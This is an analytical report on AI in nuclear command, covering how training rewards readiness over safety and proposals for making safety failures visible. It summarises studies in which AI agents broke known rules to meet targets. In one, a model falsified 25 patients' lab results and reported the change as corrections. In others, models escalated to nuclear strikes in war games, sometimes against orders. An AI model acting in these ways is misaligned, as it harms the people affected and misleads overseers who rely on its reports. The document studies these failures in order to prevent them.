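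In reinforcement learning, the other common method, the model acts in a game or simulation and receives a score. The computer then adjusts the numbers to make actions that led to high scores more likely.

Suppose engineers use reinforcement learning to train a program that forwards launch orders to crews, with this score:

score = orders delivered on time − 1,000,000 × forged orders delivered

If no simulated run contains a forged order, the second term is a million times zero in every run, so every adjustment to the program comes from the first term. Raising the penalty to a billion, or deleting it, would produce the same program. Similarly, when engineers train a program on examples, they can count a mistake about a forged order as a thousand times worse than any other, but the extra weight has no effect if the records contain no forged orders.

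A very rare failure is often missing from training too. If it happens once in ten million runs, there is about a 90 percent chance that a million training runs won't include it. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that methods based on ordinary random sampling can't give the necessary guarantees against such failures, and estimates that these methods made up perhaps 99 percent of reinforcement learning research at the time.

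A program can also forget a penalty once it has learned to avoid the failure that triggers it. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues trained a program to play the video game Pong and declared the bottom of the screen a catastrophe zone. At first a person blocked every move into the zone. Then the blocking stopped, and the program lost more points for entering than it could ever win in a game. It mostly stayed out but never stopped entering entirely. The paper found that the program was forgetting the penalty and had to enter the zone again to relearn it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) explains that programs forget because situations they no longer meet shrink to a tiny share of their training data. Managers who cut inspections after years without an accident make a similar mistake.

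### How sure should a warning program be?

A warning program can take account of a disaster that has never happened if its designers put the cost into its decision rule. Let p be the probability that an attack is under way, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed attack. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

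p > F / (F + M)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives this formula and credits the reasoning to Elkan. The training score multiplied its penalty by a count of accidents, but this formula multiplies the costs by a probability, which can be above zero even when the count is still zero.

| How the designers count the two errors | F | M | Raise the alarm when p is above |
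|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally bad | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A missed attack is 99 times worse | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Only missed attacks count | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The program always raises the alarm at a threshold of 0 percent, because no event is certain to be harmless. If only false alarms counted, the threshold would be 100 percent and the program would never raise the alarm.

How much weight each error should get depends on what the alarm does. If it only brings a few officers onto a telephone line, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, and a threshold of 1 percent may be sensible. If it gives the president ten minutes to decide on retaliation, a false alarm could start a nuclear war. M is also smaller than it first appears, because the warheads will land whether or not the program detects them. It covers only the extra harm from responding late, and a country with well-hidden submarines can still retaliate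 after the attack. If its leaders judged a false alarm that reached the president to be nine times worse than a missed attack, the threshold would be 90 percent.

In practice, people often set F and M without writing either down. An engineer who trains a program to make as few mistakes as possible has made them equal, because the standard count treats both errors as equally bad (*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, 2023). An official who writes a detection rate and a false-alarm rate into a contract also trades one error against the other, as does a commander who lowers the threshold after a bad exercise. Anyone who sets the threshold at 1 percent implicitly treats a missed attack as 99 times worse than a false alarm.

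The rule also needs trustworthy probabilities. *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that a threshold based on the harm from each kind of error requires calibrated estimates. If the estimates are calibrated, about one in ten events rated at 10 percent will be a real attack. A program trained on exercises full of attacks will usually overestimate the chance of an attack in ordinary service. Engineers can try to correct the estimates, but they have no real nuclear attacks to check the correction against.

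### Three places where readiness gets rewarded

The training objective can favor readiness directly by rewarding speed and detection but not caution. Even if the engineers get the objective right, human ratings and the choice between versions of the model can bring the imbalance back.

Companies that build language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, commonly have people rate the models' answers, then train the models to produce answers that people would rate highly. Suppose a military trains a program this way, and officers compare two of its assessments of the same sensor readings during an exercise. One reports a probable attack after five seconds. The other takes forty seconds and recommends calling the satellite's ground station. The exercise contains many attacks, so the quick answer is usually right. If the officers prefer it, they teach the program not to recommend the call, even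 though nobody wrote down that speed matters more than checking.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) scores models by how often they refuse questions developed by veterans of the US Army and special forces, and argues for a goal of zero refusals. Soldiers have good reason to be annoyed when a model won't answer a legitimate question. But when a score counts only refusals, a model gets no credit for refusing when it should.

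The choice of which version to keep can shift a program without any change to its training objective. Suppose a warning program starts out sounding the alarm when the estimated probability of an attack reaches 16 percent. Each year the contractor produces several versions that differ slightly by chance, and the military keeps the one that detected simulated attacks fastest. If each winner's threshold is half the previous one, it will be 0.5 percent after five years. Without anyone deciding on it, the program will have gone from treating a missed attack as about five times worse than a false alarm to treating it as 199 times worse.

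### Agents with a target and a rule

The public can't observe nuclear AI systems under these pressures. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on language models working as agents in simulated workplaces. The experiments varied the models' instructions without changing their training, so the results show how models handle a conflict between a target and a rule, but not what caused them to handle it that way.

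*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 tasks in which a performance target conflicted with a legal, ethical or safety limit. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database were eligible. The other 25 had a lab result of 10.5, just above the cutoff of 10. One model called those results data entry errors, overwrote all 25 with lower numbers and reported that it had corrected the data.

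A panel of four AI models judged the runs. The share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20, and nine of the twelve models had rates of 25 percent or more. The researchers calculate that a model with a true failure rate of almost 9 percent could still score zero. They also warn that the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen in real use. Every task came in two versions, one that required the model to meet a target and one that only made meeting it attractive. No version left the target out, so the study can't show how many violations the target caused.

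Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested 12 models in 97 office scenarios where an agent could finish the job only by breaking a rule, for example by paying a bill that lacked a second signature. Everyone who could approve an exception was away. They ran the scenarios with and without added pressure. In the runs with pressure, the agent had instructions to keep going until the job was done, and software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped.

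| Where the agent found the rule | Violations without pressure | Violations with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's own instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. Without pressure, six of them broke the documents' rules in at least half of their runs, while the other six did so in 6.2 percent or less. Ignorance of the rules explains few of the violations. In 98.3 percent of the violations of the documents' rules under pressure, the rule had appeared in the agent's data before it first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule in its own reasoning before breaking it.

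The rule's location affected violations more than the pressure did. Removing the pressure cut violations of rules placed in documents from 43.6 to 32.2 percent. Moving the same rules into the user's instruction cut violations to 8.5 percent, even with the pressure still on. If military agents behaved the same way, a safety rule in a manual would influence them less than a target in the day's orders.

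### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have run language models through war games for several years. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a 2025 study of 12 models in which some carried out nuclear strikes against orders.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose from a list of moves that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing.

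GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between games. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and never won. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 percent. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different crisis stories, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. He guesses that human ratings taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, but that the prospect of certain defeat led it to escalate anyway. If so, human ratings can also make a model more careful, but he can't check this without access to OpenAI's training.

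The simulation also included occasional accidents, in which the software replaced a model's move with a more violent one to represent a technical failure, a garbled message or an unauthorized act. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but accidents twice escalated its move to that level, from a final nuclear warning in one game and from a wider nuclear campaign in the other. A score based only on the model's choices would not reflect the danger of choosing moves so close to all-out war.

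*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found calmer behavior in about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers. They rarely chose actual use, and even the model that chose it most often did so only 1.9 percent of the time. The answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked the same crisis question five times with the options in random order, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the questions.

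Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they count. Payne's games had about 31 moves each, counting both sides, and a game fell among the 95 percent if it included even one nuclear strike. If each move had an independent 1.9 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45 percent of such games would include one. At 10 percent per move, about 96 percent would. Moves in a real game aren't independent, and Payne's models faced opponents who were also escalating, so this arithmetic shows only that a choice that is rare on any one move can still occur in many games when each game has many moves.

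*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) comes closest to testing how models respond when a harm is left out. Touchent asked nine models to advise a country on its last move in a board game. The country's opponent couldn't retaliate, its leadership expected a win, and the prompt didn't mention civilians or any other harm to people. Four of the models recommended a nuclear launch in at least 83 percent of runs under every condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of runs even when its side was sure to win without launching. Its reasoning in one of these runs included the claim that "the marginal cost of launching is zero", which was true of the game as the prompt described it.

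But the same model could also consider the missing harm on its own. Given the same English prompt, it launched in 93 percent of runs when Touchent told it to reason in English and in 37 percent when he told it to reason in Japanese. In his main experiment, its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral consequences and millions of lives. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about nuclear war, so the disaster isn't entirely missing from their training. A program trained only on sensor data wouldn't have this knowledge. Even in a language model, the knowledge is a poor safeguard if its effect depends so much on the language the model reasons in.

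### What engineers can do about it

Engineers can simulate the missing failure so that the penalty for it affects training. But they must first think of the failure, such as the faulty chip of 1980, and understand it well enough to simulate it. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* proposes searching for conditions that make a program fail. This search can find combinations that nobody thought of, but only among the parts the simulator contains. People are especially hard to simulate, and Saunders and colleagues point out that tasks involving people are also the most safety-critical. Simulated failures can also reduce readiness. Nobody knows what share of real orders would be forged, and if half of the simulated ones are, the program may learn to reject too many genuine orders.

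Setting explicit costs, as in the alarm formula, requires less foresight, because officials can decide how bad a mistaken launch would be without knowing which part will break. But the program must still estimate the probability of an attack, and an unforeseen fault can ruin that estimate. If its training data included no broken chips, it may report a 99 percent chance of attack when one fails, and no sensible choice of the costs F and M will stop the alarm.

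A hard constraint outside the model, such as a lock on the launch command, doesn't depend on the model's estimates. Its designers need to know which action to forbid, but not what might lead to it. This works best when the forbidden action is easy to recognize. Saunders and colleagues had a person watch three video games for four and a half hours and block catastrophic moves, then trained a second program to take over the blocking. In Pong, it blocked every catastrophe, even for a player trained to seek them out. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, deaths fell by a factor of 50 but didn't stop, and the player found situations that fooled the blocker.

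*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) assumes that designers can't foresee every catastrophic action, and it aims to keep a program from repeating one. That would be too late for a nuclear launch, because even the first would be a catastrophe. A lock also can't stop a program from misleading people.

Engineers can also train a program to abstain and hand doubtful cases to people. It might raise the alarm above 90 percent probability, dismiss events below 1 percent and pass on everything in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes one such method, where the width of the middle band depends on a threshold that someone has to choose. If exercises reward speed, that person will probably be under pressure to narrow the band, because each case sent to an officer takes time.

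Abstaining has limits in theory too. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that when some mistakes are irreparable, a learning program that doesn't constantly ask its human mentor for help will, in general, almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Under narrower conditions, it can ask less and less often and still do well. In a later proof, from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the program asks whenever a situation is unlike any it has seen before.

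This approach works only if the failure looks unfamiliar to the program, though nobody has to know the failure in advance. A program trained on simulated attacks might have classified the false alarm of November 1979 as highly familiar and not asked its mentor for help. The mentor must also know what to do, and an officer with a few minutes and the same data may not know either.

### Could a machine do better than people?

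Organizations often change their habits only after an accident, as the United States did with its airborne bombers after the Thule crash. They can also write rules in advance, as nuclear forces have done with the two-person rule, but people can gradually stop following a rule, as they did at Minot. A warning program's decision rule could include a high penalty for false alarms from its first day in service. Unless engineers retrained it, the program would still apply the same threshold after twenty quiet years, when officers might have become careless.

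Human officers do have one advantage, because they know without being told that nuclear war would be terrible. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, argue that a computer gives no weight to the consequences of using nuclear weapons unless someone programs it to. They think this could make an automated threat more believable, since the machine would carry it out even when a human leader would back down. Their experiments with British members of Parliament and the public gave this idea some support, though the results were inconsistent. A government that wanted a machine to make its threats more believable would have a reason not to program it to weigh the consequences of nuclear war.

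## How could safety failures be made as visible as readiness failures?

A missed launch in a drill is recorded because somebody planned and scored the drill. Armed forces could create similar records for safety by calculating the risk of an accident, running drills with forged orders and false warnings, or protecting people who report their own mistakes. They could also test each AI system against a common standard and give somebody outside the program the power to stop it.

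### A ceiling on the risk of a launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want nuclear-armed states to agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as one in 10 million a year. Engineers would estimate the risk for a whole command system, including its AI, and change the design if the estimate exceeded that limit. Saltini and Pan count a launch ordered on a false warning as accidental, so the limit would cover mistaken use, which a promise to keep a human in the loop doesn't prevent.

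The idea of regulating safety by results is borrowed from civil nuclear power. American regulators used to tell reactor builders which safety features to install. After a 1975 study estimated the chances of various accidents, and especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they began to specify results instead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the example of a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, which lets the skydiver choose a ripcord or an automatic device. In 1986 the commission set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Rules of this kind still apply when the technology changes, which matters for AI because it changes so fast.

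Engineers can calculate the figure with a fault tree, working back from the launch. They multiply the probabilities when several things must all go wrong, and add them when any one is enough. Adding is accurate as long as the probabilities are small.

Suppose an AI program reports a convincing but false attack once every ten years. An automatic cross-check misses one such report in 1,000, and so do the officers who look at the source data. To be cautious, the engineers assume that any report that gets past both leads to a launch. If the two safeguards fail independently, the risk per year is

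0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001

or one in 10 million, exactly at the ceiling. But now suppose that the cross-check and the officers get their data through the same computer, and that this computer causes one false report in 100. Both safeguards then see the same false picture, and both fail. The risk becomes about 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000 a year, which is 10,000 times the ceiling. Even if the shared computer caused only one false report in a million, the risk would be double the original figure.

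The engineers can also leave a branch off the tree, and sometimes the missing branch is a safeguard. Dulac and colleagues describe a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. A tree that listed the zirconium only as protection would have left out that accident.

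Nobody could check the final figure against experience, since that would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch. Reactor operators have a similar problem, but they can at least count how often pumps and valves fail, while nobody has a similar count of how often presidents make the wrong decision when they face a false warning. Saltini and Pan concede that the method has trouble with human and organizational failures, and that regulators therefore still require layers of backup safeguards.

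The history of American warheads offers some evidence that a numerical safety limit, even an unverifiable one, can expose bad designs if somebody checks the weapons against it. Without that check, the limit may only reassure designers. Sandia produced a report on acceptable probabilities of premature detonation in 1957, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks*. Less than four years later, all but one of the safety devices failed on one of the Goldsboro bombs. The modern limits are one in a million for an accident and one in a billion for normal storage, according to an expert quoted in Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?*. *Nuclear weapon safety* reports that a panel compared the stockpile with the modern safety criteria and found that most of the weapons would have to be modified or retired. For some weapons, the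 panel didn't have the data for a credible analysis.

The Pentagon already does some of this work. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, calls for a study of how each weapon system might launch inadvertently, usually with a fault tree or a similar method. The study "may or may not be quantitative", and its purpose is to make such a launch as unlikely as possible, but the chapter sets no maximum acceptable probability. The chapter lists missiles, bombs, launch platforms and control systems for examination, but not the sensors and software that produce warnings, where much of the risk from AI would arise.

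Saltini and Pan accept that countries may find the risk impossible to calculate with confidence. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would show that promises of human control aren't enough. A more practical benefit is that engineers could compare designs. If one design lets ten times as many false warnings reach the president as another, it is about ten times as dangerous, however likely he is to believe one. (This breaks down if the first design's warnings are also more convincing.)

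### Drills that reward refusal

Instructors could mix forged orders and false warnings into routine drills and count a correct refusal as a success. Airports already do something similar when they insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that screeners check. No prominent public proposal describes quite this kind of drill. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) comes closest. It recommends testing AI for false alarms and manipulation by adversaries, and testing the people and the AI together in realistic conditions.

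If five of 100 practice orders are forged, a crew that accepts every order would score 95 percent on overall accuracy. An evaluator could instead average the share of valid orders the crew accepted and the share of forged orders it refused. That crew would then score 50 percent, as would a crew that refused every order.

Commanders will worry that these drills teach crews to doubt valid orders. If half of all practice orders are forged, a crew may start to expect forgeries and hesitate over a real order when it has only minutes to act. But a launch crew checks an order by comparing codes, which doesn't require judging whether war seems likely, and a valid order has the right codes. Instructors could also keep forgeries rare and record how many valid orders crews rejected or delayed. If that number rose from one in 100 to three in 100, the commander would know how much the drills had hurt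 readiness. He might then cancel them, because he would have no count of prevented launches to weigh against that harm.

Officers who judge warnings are harder to score, because a false alarm can look exactly like a real attack. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the night in 1983 when a partly automated Soviet system wrongly reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false. If evaluators rewarded every officer who did the same in a drill, they would also reward officers who dismissed every warning. They could instead score whether an officer looked for independent confirmation and reported honestly how sure he was.

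The drills could also cause false alarms. Those of November 1979 and June 1980 both began with test material that appeared on live displays as an attack. Instructors would therefore have to keep forged orders and false warnings on isolated training equipment. But crews using it would know they were in a drill and might be more careful than usual.

### Reports without punishment

A reporting scheme can collect failures that no instructor thought to include in a drill, if people are willing to describe their mistakes. In civil aviation, reports of near-collisions tripled when the regulator promised not to prosecute pilots. American pilots can also report confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

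The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a similar program for AI across the Pentagon. Service members, civilian staff and contractors would report incidents to one official, who would look for patterns and send alerts. The bill's definition of an incident includes near misses, where an AI system did something that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. If an AI warning system reported a false attack and an officer caught the mistake, that would probably count. The program would not cover incidents that didn't involve AI, such as the flight from Minot to Barksdale.

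The bill protects people who report in good faith, but less than the promise to pilots did. It rules out only punishment "on the basis of that report alone", so a commander who learned of a mistake from a report could investigate, find other evidence and punish the person who made it.

Military lawyers could object that an amnesty weakens discipline in a force that depends on it. The usual answer is to protect honest mistakes, such as misreading a screen, but not deliberate violations, such as selling nuclear codes.

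Secrecy is a harder problem. Suppose the same fault appears about once every ten years at each of five bases. Each base sees an isolated incident, but someone who reads all the reports sees the fault about every two years and may recognize the pattern. The House bill would let its official see reports from every base and give the official a way to obtain the system's logs. It would also require an annual unclassified report to Congress, which could include a classified annex. Details of nuclear incidents would probably go into the annex, where engineers and outside experts without clearance couldn't read them.

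### Someone who can say no

An independent authority could stop an unsafe system before it caused an incident. In the US Navy's SUBSAFE program, for example, managers can't certify a submarine unless separate engineering and safety offices agree. Under a similar rule for nuclear AI, a contractor would have to convince people who gain nothing from a quick deployment. A refusal to certify would go on record much as a failed launch test does.

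Nobody has publicly proposed a complete SUBSAFE for AI in nuclear command, but parts of it appear in other plans. The House bill would require someone to confirm, after the most serious incidents, that the fixes were in place before the system stayed in use. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report suggests "firebreaks", so that a tool bought for maintenance, for example, couldn't be used for decision-making without a new review, tests and approval. Congress has also protected some of the testers. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* says the secretary of defense may not eliminate certain teams that stage cyberattacks for operational tests without first giving Congress a certification.

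An authority that can stop a system also has to resist requests for exceptions. Dulac and colleagues report that the space shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers in force at any time, for a little over 4,000 of its most critical components. Each waiver let the shuttle fly with a possible problem unresolved. The Department of War's monthly board can already waive any AI requirement that isn't in a statute, so Congress would have to put the power to stop a nuclear AI system into law.

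The authority might also refuse too often, because its staff would get the blame for an accident they had allowed but probably not for delaying a good system. Delay can be dangerous. If the old warning program raises two false alarms a year and the new one would raise only one, each year of delay adds a false alarm.

Congress could reduce this problem by giving the authority a deadline and requiring it to compare each new system with the one already in use. The secretary could keep the power to overrule the authority, but only in a signed statement, which would show who had accepted the risk. Dulac and colleagues argue that engineers can't settle how much risk is acceptable, since that is partly a moral and political question.

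### A framework for testing nuclear AI

In February 2025 about 30 specialists met in Washington and found that the United States had no agreed guidance or metrics for deciding where AI belongs in NC3. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which describes the meeting, recommends comparing AI with other ways to get the same benefit. For example, a change in doctrine could give a president more time to decide without any new software.

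The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes a standard set of tests. Strategic Command would write it together with DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads, and two Pentagon policy offices. The tests would cover three kinds of failure:

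- The program makes things up. Testers would measure how often this happens with realistic data, much of it probably secret.
- People trust the program too much. Testers would watch operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.
- An enemy tampers with the program. Testers would attack it and see how both the software and its operators respond.

Testing tired people could change the results a lot. Suppose rested officers catch 95 of 100 planted errors and tired ones catch 70. Testing only rested officers would then suggest that officers miss 5 percent of the program's mistakes, even though they miss 30 percent when tired.

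More than 60 people from government, industry and research groups met for another discussion in February 2026. Many thought testing was falling behind the plans for using AI. They called current models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others, so a good result on one nuclear task is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. One panelist argued that slowness can calm a crisis by leaving time for diplomacy. If that is right, a test that counts every second saved as a benefit will sometimes give the more dangerous program a better score. The federation's report on the meeting lists policy options, which individual participants didn't necessarily endorse.

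The framework's main weakness is that the memo would have Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office run it. Strategic Command wants the AI, and since January 2026 the AI office has had orders to report monthly on how quickly its leading projects deploy, so neither is well placed to fail a program. The memo also proposes adding DARPA and the AI office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves trade-offs in the arsenal. That would help because more senior officials would hear about the results, but someone would still need the power to act on a bad one.

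### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Failure it reveals | Cost in readiness | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on launch risk | Weak designs and shared causes that engineers can foresee | Extra checks may delay or block valid orders | Assume that safeguards are independent, or leave out awkward branches |
| Scored refusal drills | Crews and officers who have stopped checking | Training time, and some valid orders doubted | Tip off crews about which messages are forged |
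| Protected reporting | Surprises that somebody noticed | Staff time, and systems withdrawn for repair | Discourage reports so that the count looks low |
| Independent stop authority | Systems that can't pass an outside review | Useful systems arrive late | Collect waivers, or label a decision tool as maintenance software |
| Testing framework for AI | Invented data, overtrust and weakness against attack | Testing delays deployment | Test rested operators on easy cases |

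The table also shows why no single proposal would be enough. The ceiling and the drills depend on somebody imagining the failure first. Reporting can reveal failures nobody imagined, but only after the system is in use, and only if somebody notices the near miss.

### What governments have adopted

By late 2026 no government had publicly adopted any of the five in full for AI in nuclear command. The United States had come closest with the testing framework. Its defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard assessment of the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to Basumallik and colleagues. ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, a summary by an advocacy group, says the level of scrutiny should depend on the risk of each use, and that the Pentagon must set up a process for approving uses. The framework isn't due until June 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.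 It also covers the whole department, and the Federation of American Scientists warned in a 2026 report against assuming that general frameworks will work for nuclear systems.

The reporting program was still only in a bill. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House passed the bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, after a vote to begin debate on the Senate's version had failed. The Senate committee's draft has its own repository of AI failures and near misses, so some version of the program may well survive the negotiations.

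Su and colleagues report that when Britain's Ministry of Defence was asked about nuclear command, it said in 2025 that it was researching the risks of AI in sensitive applications. They suggest that any country reviewing its nuclear safeguards, as the United States began to do in 2022, should also look for ways its AI models could fail. Such a review could start by adding the warning software to existing fault trees.
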